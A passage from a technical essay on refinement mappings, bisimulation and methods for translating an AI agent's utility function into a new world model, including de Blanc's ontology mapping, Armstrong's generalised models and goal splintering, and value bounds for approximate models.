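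The proof also revealed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own reference could detect whether another partition still has one. The team solved this by requiring whoever sets up the system to put a spare copy of every shared reference where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.

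The theorem doesn't cover timing. A partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends, and the delay could serve as a signal. The formal model doesn't represent time explicitly, so the proof can't rule this out. Murray and colleagues also consider a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave a message there for another, and the proof might still hold.

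Secrecy can also fail when an observer sees details that the map to the abstract model discards. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with message queues. In the specification, a message sent to a full queue silently disappears, but in the implementation the sender gets an error, so the receiver can signal to the sender by filling and emptying its queue. The standard check still succeeds if it compares only the messages in the queues. In the box example, a proof that the choice of *room* reveals nothing about the owner would not cover neighbours who can see where in the room the box is.

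Sun and colleagues address this by pairing each step of the implementation with an abstract step that has the same status under the security policy. The implementation's step may then reveal something to an observer only if the abstract step does. They used this method to find two hidden channels in a multicore safety standard for partitioned operating systems and to prove a revised version secure. They report that it added little work to an ordinary refinement proof.

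### When a correct implementation changes the odds

Probabilities are properties of the whole set of runs too, and an implementation can change them even if every run is correct. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) shows this for objects shared by several processes. The usual standard of correctness for such objects is linearizability, which requires each operation to appear to happen at one instant between its start and its end, even if it takes many steps.

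One of their examples is a register that holds 0, 1 or 2 and starts at 1. A writer writes 2, then flips a fair coin and writes either 0 or 2. A reader reads the register once. We assume the worst case, in which a scheduler orders their steps to make the reader's average result as low as possible. If reading and writing each take a single step, the scheduler can't get the average below 1. Reading before the writes gives 1, reading between them gives 2, and reading after them gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

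A well-known implementation stores the number in three one-bit slots, numbered 0 to 2, and the lowest slot that contains a 1 gives the value. The reader goes up the slots until it finds a 1, then goes back down to check whether a lower slot has changed. The scheduler pauses the reader after it has found slot 0 empty and a 1 in slot 1. Then the writer runs to completion. If the coin chose 0, slot 0 now contains a 1, so the reader finds it on the way down and returns 0. If the coin chose 2, slot 0 is still empty and the reader returns 1. The average is now ½.

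Both results are legitimate, since a reader could get 0 by reading at the end and 1 by reading at the beginning. But the implementation doesn't settle when the read happened until after the coin has landed. The same was true of the reader of several memory slots in the previous section, and its proof needed a prophecy variable. The scheduler here doesn't have to see the coin, because it can fix the whole order of moves in advance.

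Golab and colleagues propose a stricter standard, strong linearizability. It requires that the order in which operations appear to have happened only grow at the end as a run continues. They prove that under this standard, a scheduler that sees each coin flip as it happens gains nothing from the implementation, and that in general no weaker condition is enough. For a scheduler that sees a coin flip only when the same process next uses a shared object, they prove that no such general condition exists. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) provides a way to reason directly about schedulers that fix their plan before any coin flip. In a model of a building, the scheduler stands for whatever the model leaves open, such as when someone walks through a door, so a guarantee about probabilities depends on what can influence those events.

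*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) extends this result to all hyperproperties. It defines strong observational refinement, which requires that for every scheduler of a program using the implementation, some scheduler of the same program using the abstract object produces exactly the same set of observations. The schedulers must be deterministic, meaning that what has happened so far determines how they settle each of the object's choices. Attiya and Enea prove that this refinement preserves every hyperproperty of the program, including probabilistic ones if the program, not the object, makes the random choices. They also prove that strong observational refinement holds exactly when there is a forward simulation from the implementation to the abstract object.

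This is consistent with the secrecy example, even though a refinement mapping is a forward simulation in which each state has exactly one partner. Attiya and Enea count a program as satisfying a hyperproperty only if it does so under *every* deterministic scheduler. For the system that outputs 0, 1 or h, one such scheduler picks h every time. By that standard the specification was never secret, so the implementation did not lose secrecy. The seL4 team had reached much the same conclusion, that a specification has to be secure however someone settles its open choices.

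The theorem needed a correction because Attiya and Enea considered only finite runs. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with infinite runs. Two processes each try to add to a shared counter, and an attempt fails if the other process starts one at the wrong moment. A scheduler can alternate between them so that neither ever finishes. A forward simulation still exists, because each failed attempt maps to no change, but both processes would finish if they used a counter that adds in one step. Derrick and colleagues add a condition that rules out an endless series of steps that map to no change, and prove that a forward simulation with this condition is sufficient. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications* (2024) cites a later proof that a weaker form of the condition is necessary and sufficient.

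If no forward simulation exists, as with the algorithm that reads several memory slots, a less abstract specification may help. That algorithm has a forward simulation to nearly the same system that Lamport and Merz used as an intermediate step in their proof. Attiya and Enea recommend using that system as the specification when probabilities or secrecy matter, because it makes the scheduler's extra power explicit.

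### Preserving expected value

An agent usually tries to maximise the expected value of its utility function. McIver and Morgan's *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems* also defines refinement in terms of expected value. Their programs can contain coin flips with known probabilities and open choices, about which nothing is known. Given a score for each final state, they calculate the highest expected score that a program guarantees, taking the weighted average over the outcomes of a coin flip and the minimum over the alternatives in an open choice. One program refines another if its guaranteed expected score is at least as high from every starting state and for *every* non-negative way of scoring the final states.

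Both programs must have the same states, so to compare two world models we have to insert φ. Write x for a new state, x′ for the new state after the robot has carried out some plan, and s′ for the old model's state after the same plan. The condition becomes

min E[U(φ(x′)), starting from x] ≥ min E[U(s′), starting from φ(x)]

for every x and every non-negative U on the old states, where min ranges over the ways of settling the open choices.

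Suppose that in the old model, the chance that a push gets the box into room B is between 0.8 and 0.9. With a score of 1 for room B, the guarantee is 0.8. If the chance in the new model is 0.85 from every position, the condition holds. If it is 0.95, the robot does better at its goal, but the condition fails. The condition applies to every score, including one that gives 1 to room A, and the guarantee for that score falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

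Requiring this of every score, even ones nobody cares about, is useful because plans have several stages. If a second stage follows the push, the right score for the push is the expected final result from wherever the box ends up, which is a different function of the state from U. Covering every score lets a verifier check each stage separately and then combine them. McIver and Morgan do this for a program that picks one of several options with equal probability by flipping fair coins. With three options, the inner part picks a number from 0 to 3, and the outer part tries again if the number is 3. Once they have proved that the inner part gives each number a probability of at least ¼, they don't need to look at its code again.

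The definition also handles the secret bit h correctly if the specification chooses the output with a fair coin. If a run scores 1 when the output differs from h and 0 otherwise, the coin guarantees an expected score of ½. A program that outputs h always scores 0, so it is not a refinement. If the specification leaves the output open instead, it guarantees only 0, so this score does not rule out the program that outputs h.

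Of the methods in this section, probabilistic refinement comes closest to preserving a utility function, but it requires the function to have a lowest value, so that adding a constant can make it non-negative. It also counts a run that never ends as zero, the worst possible score. The new model's probabilities must lie within the range that the old model left open. If the old model gave exactly 0.8 and the new one gives 0.79, the new model does not refine the old one, and one needs a bound on how much the difference can reduce expected utility. McIver and Morgan recommend building a tolerance for such differences into the specification from the start.

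Even then, the method preserves a minimum for each plan but not their ranking. Suppose the old model gives plan 1 a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.7, and plan 2 a chance between 0.5 and 0.95. A cautious robot picks plan 1 because its minimum is higher. If the new model puts the chances at 0.65 and 0.9, both plans satisfy the condition, but the robot now picks plan 2. Its expected result can't be worse than the old guarantee, as long as every old plan is still available. But an auditor who studied what the robot would do under the old model will have examined plan 1, which the robot no longer picks.

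| Goal | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The box never leaves room B | A refinement mapping; the conditions on initial states and single steps are enough |
| Achieve | The box eventually reaches room B | A refinement mapping that also meets the liveness condition |
| Maximise expected value | The box is as likely as possible to end up in room B | Probabilistic refinement through φ, which preserves each plan's guaranteed minimum but not the ranking of plans |
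| Keep private | The neighbours can't tell from the box whether the owner is at home | A refinement mapping that keeps everything the neighbours can see, and an old model that leaves open no choice visible to them |
| Treat equally | Tenants who make the same request get the same service | A refinement mapping that keeps every difference in service that matters; for equal rates between groups, probabilistic refinement of an old model with exact probabilities |

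## How did early proposals translate an AI agent's goal into a new model?

The conditions for a refinement mapping let a verifier check an existing map. An agent that has just replaced its world model has no map between the old model and the new one, and the two usually contradict each other somewhere. In 2011, de Blanc proposed using the two models to compute a map, by searching for the one that makes them agree best.

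The idea was to translate the agent's goal before switching the agent on. A programmer writes a utility function for one model that people understand, and a procedure translates it into every other model the agent might come to believe, so that the agent always has a complete goal. The paper works out how to translate from one old model to one new one.

### Models as tables of probabilities

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading can be random. The two models must have the same actions and the same possible readings, because these belong to the agent's body, not its theory of the world.

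A model with n states consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and one output matrix A. Column j of Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state when the current state is j, and column j of A lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in state j. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

Here the map φ is stochastic: it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states. The pulled-back goal U(φ(x)) is then an average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

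1. It should depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for labels, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

The third requirement is the one that matters in practice. The argument for it is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other. (Structure can't settle everything, since it can't rule out the map with the rooms swapped.)

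An isomorphism has an inverse, so the method also involves finding a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones. This map is written φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. One can then predict the effect of action x in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the old model's transition, and translating the result back. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. Using the new model to predict the old one gives φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, which should be close to T₀ˣ. Sensor readings need no translation back, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. This is an approximate version of bisimulation, in which each of two systems can match the other's steps.

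To measure closeness, the method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow the paper's text rather than its displayed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. Those products are not generally defined. For example, A₀ has one row for each sensor reading, but φ⁻¹ can only multiply a matrix with one row for each old state.

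### A corridor with one square too many

De Blanc tested the method on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

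Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. One could make a weaker case for the square next to it, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought, but any other answer looks wrong.

The program used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until it finds no more. It got stuck at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

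| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The goal stays at the right end, and the new middle square counts as half of each old middle square. Translating either old middle square into the new model and back returns the same square with a probability of about 0.85, so little information is lost.

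This goal was easy to translate, though, because the sensor identifies the right end in both models. The sensor terms alone are enough to match new square 5 with old square 4. The transition terms matter only for the squares in between, and the paper doesn't test a goal there. If the goal had been to stand in old square 2, the same φ would give new square 2 a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent would go to new square 2. That is right if the owner wanted the agent next to the left end, but less clearly right if they wanted it a third of the way along.

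De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. For the box example, with positions rounded to the nearest centimetre, each transition matrix of the new model would have 160 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. De Blanc also leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when the states are continuous. The box example has at least two of these problems.

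### The same corridor under refinement

Refinement gives a different answer for the corridor, and the difference depends on whether the agent's commands count as visible.

If they don't, exact refinement mappings exist. The ends must map to the ends because the sensor reading is visible. New square 2 must then map to old square 2, and new square 4 to old square 3, because otherwise the steps to and from the ends would have no counterpart. New square 3 can map to either old middle square. Either way, one move in the middle of the corridor maps to "no change", which refinement allows. So there are exactly two refinement mappings, and both keep the goal at the right end. The φ that hill-climbing found is roughly their average.

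If the commands are visible, no refinement mapping exists. Suppose new square 3 maps to old square 2. Then the command "right" in new square 2 leaves the agent in old square 2, but in the old model that command moves it to square 3. Mapping new square 3 to old square 3 creates the same problem one step later. The new model doesn't implement the old one because the old one falsely predicts that the agent will see the right end after three moves from the left end, when it takes four.

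A verifier would stop there and report the step that failed. De Blanc's method returns the best available compromise, which is more useful to an agent that has to act. But unlike a refinement mapping, the compromise isn't supported by a theorem. A low sum of divergences doesn't by itself show how well the agent will do by the standards of the old goal, and the corridor's sum isn't especially low, since the old model is bad at predicting which of three middle squares comes next.

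Refinement also requires a match in only one direction, so the new state need not be recoverable from the old one. The round trip through φ⁻¹ does require this, so it penalises φ for discarding detail, which any map to a coarser model has to do. This penalty can favour the wrong map. Suppose the wall in the box example stands 2 metres from the western end instead of 5, and no sensor tells the rooms apart. For the command "stay put", the true map leaves 80,000 possible positions for the box if it is in the small room and 320,000 if it is in the large one. A map that divides the floor into equal halves, regardless of the wall, leaves 200,000 in either case, and its total divergence for that command is about 77,000 lower. The old model has only two states, so only two columns per command can offset that difference.

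One could drop φ⁻¹ and compare φT₁ˣ with T₀ˣφ instead. The two are equal when taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then taking a step. This condition is much closer to the step condition in refinement.

### Ten new positions for each old one

The formula U(φ(x)) has a problem even when φ is perfect. A critic of the method gave this example in 2013. A robot's universe is a line of positions from 0 to 9, and its utility is its position, so it wants to reach 9. Then it learns to see ten times as finely, and the positions run from 0 to 99. The obvious φ divides the new position by ten and rounds down. Every position from 30 to 39 now has utility 3, so the robot gains nothing by moving from 30 to 39 but gains a whole point by moving from 39 to 40.

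The robot presumably wants something like x/10, which rises steadily. To find such a function in general, the critic suggested defining a prior probability distribution over utility functions on the new model, then picking the most probable one whose average over each fibre equals the old utility. In this example, x/10 averages 3.45 over positions 30 to 39, so it meets the condition once we subtract 0.45 everywhere, which changes no preferences.

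But the staircase and a function that slopes the wrong way inside every group of ten both have the same averages. The averages don't determine how the function varies inside a fibre, so the prior has to. It might favour functions that are smooth, that respect the symmetries of the new model, or that a short program can compute. The critic called such considerations "meta-preferences" and admitted that this only names what is missing. The designer has to supply them in addition to the goal.

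An average of 1 over room B would still let the box's owner want the door kept clear, but a general preference for smoothness wouldn't produce that wish without some knowledge of what doors are for. Averages over fibres also don't help with something entirely new. If a designer makes an agent cautious about gambling with one resource, that goal doesn't determine how cautious the agent should be with a resource it discovers later.

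One reply is that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the translated goal averages the utilities of old states and doesn't have to jump between neighboring new states. In the corridor example, if the utility is the number of the old square, the five new squares score 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. A deterministic map would have to give at least two of them the same score.

However, the reply fails for the critic's own example. Suppose each command moves the robot one position in the old model and ten in the new one, which is the same distance on the ground. The robot stays where it is if there isn't room, and its sensors give no information about position. Dividing by ten and rounding down then matches the old model's transitions perfectly. The new model's transitions are harder to match, because translating back from an old position means guessing among ten new ones. Over the two commands together,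 no choice of φ and φ⁻¹ can beat odds of one in ten, and the rounding map achieves those odds, so the method returns the staircase.

I think the critic's point about fibres still holds. The corridor example gave a smooth result only because four squares don't map evenly onto five. The blur in φ comes from a mismatch between the models' predictions, not from what anyone wants. With a goal like "the box is in room B", the same kind of blur would give half credit to a box in the doorway, even if the owner would rather have it anywhere else.

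The critic also doubted that an agent would have to compute φ at all, since whatever persuades it to adopt a new theory will usually suggest a map as well. Special relativity, for example, replaced the rule that velocities u and v add up to u + v with

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two rules give almost the same answer, so anyone who learned the new rule could see how the old one fitted in.

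This describes physics fairly well, because a new theory there has to explain why its predecessor worked so well. Even in physics, though, the mapping is incomplete. A goal about what is happening everywhere "right now" has no single translation into relativity, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Training a neural network on sensor data imposes no similar requirement to account for an earlier network. The new network can predict better without containing anything that relates the two.

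### Armstrong's generalised models

De Blanc's matrices require the two models to share actions, readings and time steps, but many pairs of theories share much less. A gas law, for example, relates several quantities at one moment and has no actions or time steps. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for a format that could represent nearly any model, to study the move from one imperfect model to the next. His slides, *“Generalised” Models*, cover physics from Aristotle to quantum mechanics and moral outlooks from honour to utilitarianism.

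A generalised model has three parts, written (F, E, Q):

- F is a set of features. Each has a name and a set of possible values, such as "temperature" and the positive numbers. A feature can also have several values at once or none. White light has many frequencies and no height, as *Technical Model Refinement Formalism* (Armstrong, 2020) points out.
- E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Newtonian mechanics, for instance, would leave out speeds close to that of light.
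- Q assigns probabilities to sets of environments, and may do so only partially. The ideal gas law gives the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount, but doesn't say how common any given pressure is.

Feature names have no meaning in this format. Temperature and frequency, for example, both take positive numbers as values, and only the relationships in Q distinguish them. A feature can include a time, as in "the temperature in room 3 at 12:01", so an environment can describe a whole history.

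A relation r between old and new environments connects two models. For a set X of old environments, r(X) contains every new environment related to something in X, and r⁻¹(Y) does the same in reverse for a set Y of new ones. *Generalised Models as a Category* (Armstrong, 2021) calls r a morphism, the term in category theory for a connection that respects structure, if for all X and Y

Q₀(X) ≤ Q₁(r(X)) and Q₁(Y) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(Y))

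or both sides are undefined. One can picture probability flowing along the links of the relation. Whatever flows out of X has to arrive somewhere in r(X), which may receive more from elsewhere, and the same goes for the other direction.

If each new environment has exactly one old partner, r is a coarse-graining when read from new to old and a refinement when read from old to new. If X is "box in B" and Y is the fibre of B, the first inequality means that the probability of B is at most that of its fibre, and the second means that it is at least that, so the two are equal. If room B has a probability of 0.6 in the old model, the probabilities of the eastern positions must add up to 0.6.

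A relation that links several environments to several others is much less informative. Suppose two old environments, with utilities 0 and 1, each have probability ½, as do two new ones, and r relates both old environments to both new ones. The inequalities hold, but the first new environment could get all its probability from the old one with utility 0, all from the one with utility 1, or some from each. Its translated utility could therefore be anything from 0 to 1 under the same morphism.

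### What happens to the gas laws

Armstrong's standard physical example is the step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation. The new model adds features of the particular gas, such as the volume its molecules take up, and the map back to the old model drops them. A litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure, which was one environment in the old model, corresponds to several in the new one, including one for nitrogen and one for carbon dioxide.

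The predictions change too. For one mole of any gas in one litre at 0 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 22.4 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation gives about 22.0 for nitrogen and 19.8 for carbon dioxide. Dropping the gas's identity leaves its pressure unchanged, so the carbon dioxide maps to an old environment that is impossible under the ideal gas law, and the second inequality fails.

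*Generalised Models as a Category* avoids this problem by using an intermediate model, which has the new features but still makes the old predictions. A morphism connects that model to the old one. The agent then replaces the intermediate model's probabilities with more accurate or simpler ones. Armstrong's slides describe most changes of model as "refinements followed by improvements". But the morphism covers only the added detail, and the inequalities don't apply to the improvement, which is the step in which the agent finds out that it was wrong.

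### When a goal splinters

*Technical Model Refinement Formalism* translates a reward function R on the old model into a reward function R* on the new one. Wherever φ is defined, R* must equal the pulled-back goal, R*(x) = R(φ(x)), and any R* that meets this condition is called a refactoring of R. But the new model usually covers environments that match nothing in the old one, and R* has to score those as well. A refactoring is natural if it does so in a simple way. If there isn't exactly one natural refactoring, the goal "splinters".

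A common example in this literature is a factory that sorts red, smooth cubes, called rubes, from blue, furry eggs, called bleggs. A robot's reward is the number of rubes. One refactoring of this reward counts red things, another counts cubes, and a third gives half a point for each property. All three give the same reward for every object the factory has handled so far, but different rewards for a red, furry egg. Moral terms can have the same problem. In a society where reputation, chastity and keeping one's word all went together, "honour" may have seemed like one thing. An instruction to increase it would have become ambiguous once people had some of these without the others.

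I think the splintering test is the most useful idea in Armstrong's approach. An agent would use it to detect when its goal has stopped being clear, and could then ask someone or act more cautiously. De Blanc's method, by contrast, always returns some φ, even when several others would do about as well.

The test depends heavily on the meaning of "natural". There is always a refactoring that counts every red object except the one that arrived this morning, and only a preference for simplicity excludes it. Simplicity depends on the features, so a reward that is simple in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of deviation from normal temperature.

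Natural refactorings also don't chain together as refinement mappings do. Suppose the robot's first model records only colour, and the robot trains where every red thing is a cube. Its model then expands to cover the whole world, still with colour alone, and the natural refactoring is to count red things. When the model later adds shape, the natural refactoring is again to count red things. But if the robot went directly from the training model to the final one, it couldn't tell whether the trainers were rewarding red or cubes. The stepwise route settles on red because of the order in which the robot learned things. To catch this, the robot has to compare each new model with the one it trained on, not just with the most recent one.

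Armstrong applied the idea to nearly every problem in AI safety. This blurs a distinction, important here, between failures caused by new situations and failures caused by a change of model. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will go wrong on a white cat because the case is new, although its model has not changed. An agent that replaces its model can lose track of its goal even when its surroundings stay the same.

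### Which connections between models should count?

The inequalities exclude even a simple update on new evidence. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to dry weather, and the agent then learns that it is dry. The updated model contains only the dry environment. If X is "rain", then Q₀(X) is 0.3, but r(X) is empty and has probability 0, so the first inequality fails. *Generalised Models as a Category* lists this kind of update as an example of a morphism, although it doesn't meet the definition in the same post.

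Later in 2021 Armstrong tried several weaker conditions and a measure of how far a relation is from being a morphism. This distance is the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make the inequalities hold. It is zero for a morphism, and under mild conditions the distance for two successive changes of model is at most the sum of their distances. But the distance doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. If one law gives a pressure of exactly 22.4, another gives exactly 22.0, and r relates only equal pressures, the distance is 2, the largest possible value, and it would still be 2 if the second law gave 5.

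A category theorist who examined the formalism in 2022 concluded that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms. None of the proposed conditions captured the kinds of update that people care about, and category theory could contribute little until someone settled which ones count. Part of the problem is that a relation either links two environments or doesn't, whereas the models assign probabilities. The suggested fix was to replace the relation with a joint probability distribution over pairs of environments, from which one could recover each model's own probabilities. This would also remove the ambiguity in the example with four environments, because the joint distribution assigns a probability to each link. It wouldn't by itself accommodate two models that directly contradict each other.

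Armstrong lists much the same weak points. According to the slides, the formalism doesn't integrate improvements to Q or integrate features well into the category theory, so transitions between models are "not so easy to understand". Understandable transitions were one of the four things the format was supposed to provide. In a comment under the 2021 post, Armstrong described a plan to work on practical cases of splintering first and then see whether the formalism helped.

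### From translating goals to learning them

The practical work was in machine learning. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines concept extrapolation as extending a concept safely past the point where it splinters, and calls this "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal or a reward. The method relies on retraining as new data comes in and doesn't use morphisms.

*CoinRun* (2023) applies the idea to the video game of the same name. Agents that train on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end tend to learn to run right, and they keep doing so when the coin is somewhere else. "Get the coin" and "go right" are two refactorings of the same reward. The paper's method, ACE, uses unlabelled data from the new environment to look for a diverse set of ways to extend what the agent has learned. A related published method, DivDis, trains a single network with several outputs and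 penalises them for sharing information in their predictions on unlabelled examples. Such methods let a program look for splintering. However, ACE is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to assess, and both methods deal more with new situations than with new world models.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to the original problem, although they start from the different problem of learning what people want from their feedback when those people misjudge what an AI system has done. Here the old model belongs to a human evaluator and the new one to the AI system. The evaluator thinks in terms of features of a run, and the value of the run is a weighted sum of those features. An "ontology translation" is a linear map Ψ from the AI system's features of any run to the evaluator's features of the same run.

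In the box example, the evaluator's features could be the minutes the box spends in each room, with weight 0 for room A and 1 for room B. The AI system's features are the minutes the box spends at each of 400,000 positions. Ψ adds up the minutes on each side of the wall. The transpose of Ψ maps the weights in the opposite direction, giving every eastern position a weight of 1 and every western position a weight of 0. This is the linear-algebra form of U(φ(x)).

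Lang and Forré's approach is new because nobody has to know Ψ. They prove that if a Ψ exists that also translates the evaluator's beliefs correctly, then the AI system's features can express both the evaluator's true goal and the feedback the evaluator gives. If that feedback also determines the value of every possible run, then any weights that fit the feedback give the true goal, so the AI system can learn the goal in terms of its own features without translating it.

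The second condition is demanding, as one of their examples shows. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid with a button in one square, while an evaluator watches from below, where some positions look the same. The evaluator cares about pressing the button, not about the scene's orientation. If the AI system's model allows a separate weight for every combination of positions and actions, the feedback leaves the goal ambiguous, even given that only presses can earn a reward. Requiring equal weights for scenes that are rotations or reflections of each other removes the ambiguity. The critic of 2013 also included symmetry among the meta-preferences, and in both cases somebody has to know in advance that it applies.

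For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large pretrained model as the AI system's features. They hope this will work because researchers have found linear maps from such representations to features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work.

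## When does a map between two models exist, and what does an approximate one cost?

Lang and Forré's proofs assume that a translation between the two models exists. For small models, a computer can determine whether one does, but the models must be Markov decision processes, the standard format for planning under uncertainty. These have a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(t | s, a) of moving to state t after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. A policy assigns an action to each state. Its value V(s) is the expected sum of all rewards from state s onwards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

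### Testing for an exact map

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) defines a bisimulation for these processes as a way of sorting states into classes. Two states may share a class only if every action gives them the same probability of moving into each class, though the particular states they move to can differ. They must also have the same rewards, the same labels (such as sensor readings), or both, depending on what one wants to preserve.

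To compare two models, we pool their states and sort them into classes by sensor readings. We can't sort by rewards because the new states don't have any yet. If every new state shares a class with an old state, φ can map each new state to an old one in its class.

The algorithm, called partition refinement, starts with one class for each sensor reading. It splits a class whenever two of its members have different probabilities of moving into some class. Each split can create new differences in these probabilities, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes. It separates two states only when it has to, so it finds the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest classes.

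Here is what it does with de Blanc's corridor, where the old model has four squares and the new one has five:

| Round | Classes |
|---|---|
| Start | {old 1, new 1}, {old 2, old 3, new 2, new 3, new 4}, {old 4, new 5} |
| 1 | {old 1, new 1}, {old 2, new 2}, {new 3}, {old 3, new 4}, {old 4, new 5} |
| 2 | {old 1, new 1}, {old 2}, {new 2}, {new 3}, {old 3}, {new 4}, {old 4, new 5} |
| 3 | Every square has a class of its own |

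New square 3 loses its match first because neither command takes the agent from there to an end. Its neighbours lose theirs in the next round because they lead to square 3, which is now unmatched, while the old middle squares don't lead to any unmatched square. The ends lose theirs in round 3, so adding one square leaves no exact match anywhere.

If the new model had kept the four squares and added the weather outside, which affects neither the sensor nor the agent's moves, every new state would have shared a class with exactly one old square, and φ would map it to that square by dropping the weather. But if a class contains two old states with different utilities, it doesn't determine which utility its new states should get. Rooms A and B are such a pair if no sensor distinguishes them.

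A bisimulation also requires the actions to have the same effect under the same name, which can be too strict. In the box example, the doorway is in the middle of the wall, so the northern half of the floor is a mirror image of the southern half. A bisimulation keeps the positions (4, 1) and (4, 3) apart because "20 centimetres north" moves the box towards the doorway from one and away from it from the other. A homomorphism of Markov decision processes can merge them, because it translates actions as well as states. It consists of a map φ on states and, for each state s, a map gₛ on actions. With a bar marking the smaller model, the conditions are

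R(s, a) = R̄(φ(s), gₛ(a))

P(fibre of t̄ | s, a) = P̄(t̄ | φ(s), gₛ(a))

The second condition adds up the probabilities of all the detailed states that φ sends to t̄. In the building, φ folds the northern half onto the southern half and swaps "north" with "south" in the commands, which halves the number of states.

A homomorphism preserves the value of each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Actions therefore have the same ranking in both models, and an optimal policy for the small model is still optimal when translated back to the large one. Probabilistic refinement preserves only a guaranteed minimum, so the ranking can change.

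However, exact matching rules out some maps that refinement allows, because bisimulations and homomorphisms compare the models step by step and don't allow for steps that change nothing. The map from positions to rooms fails their test because a single shift can carry the box into room B from beside the doorway but not from the far corner. A designer could combine the shifts into one long action, "take the box through the doorway", but that action would still take longer from the corner, and a discounted reward depends on how long the action takes.

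### The cost of a near miss

An exact test treats probabilities of 0.8 and 0.799 as simply different. A bisimulation metric instead gives any two states a distance, which is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. For a fixed policy, the version based on rewards is the only solution of

d(s, t) = (1 − γ)·|R(s) − R(t)| + γ·W(P(s), P(t))

Here P(s) is the distribution of the next state after s. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It measures those distances with d itself, so the definition is circular, but one can start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers settle. Delgrange and colleagues cite an earlier result that makes the metric useful here:

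|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/(1 − γ)

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step the box spends in room B, and γ is 0.99. In the old model a box in room B stays there, so the state's value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In the new model the floor slopes slightly, and at each step the box has a chance of 0.001 of rolling back into room A for good. The state's value is now 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The distance between the two "box in B" states is 0.09, so the formula allows a difference in value of 9, which is exactly the drop the slope causes.

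Computing this metric is intractable for large models. A cruder bound needs only one number, ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. (If φ connects the models, we compare the probabilities after applying φ.) Let V and V̂ be the values of one fixed policy in the two models, and let Δ be the largest difference between them in any state. The rewards are the same, so any difference comes from the next step:

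V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·Σ P(t)·[V(t) − V̂(t)] + γ·Σ [P(t) − P̂(t)]·V̂(t)

The first sum is an average of differences that are each at most Δ, so it contributes at most γΔ. In the second sum, the models disagree about where a share ε of the probability goes. That can change the average by at most ε times the gap between the best and worst values. Together these give Δ ≤ γΔ + γ·ε·(range of values), and therefore

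Δ ≤ γ·ε·(range of values)/(1 − γ)

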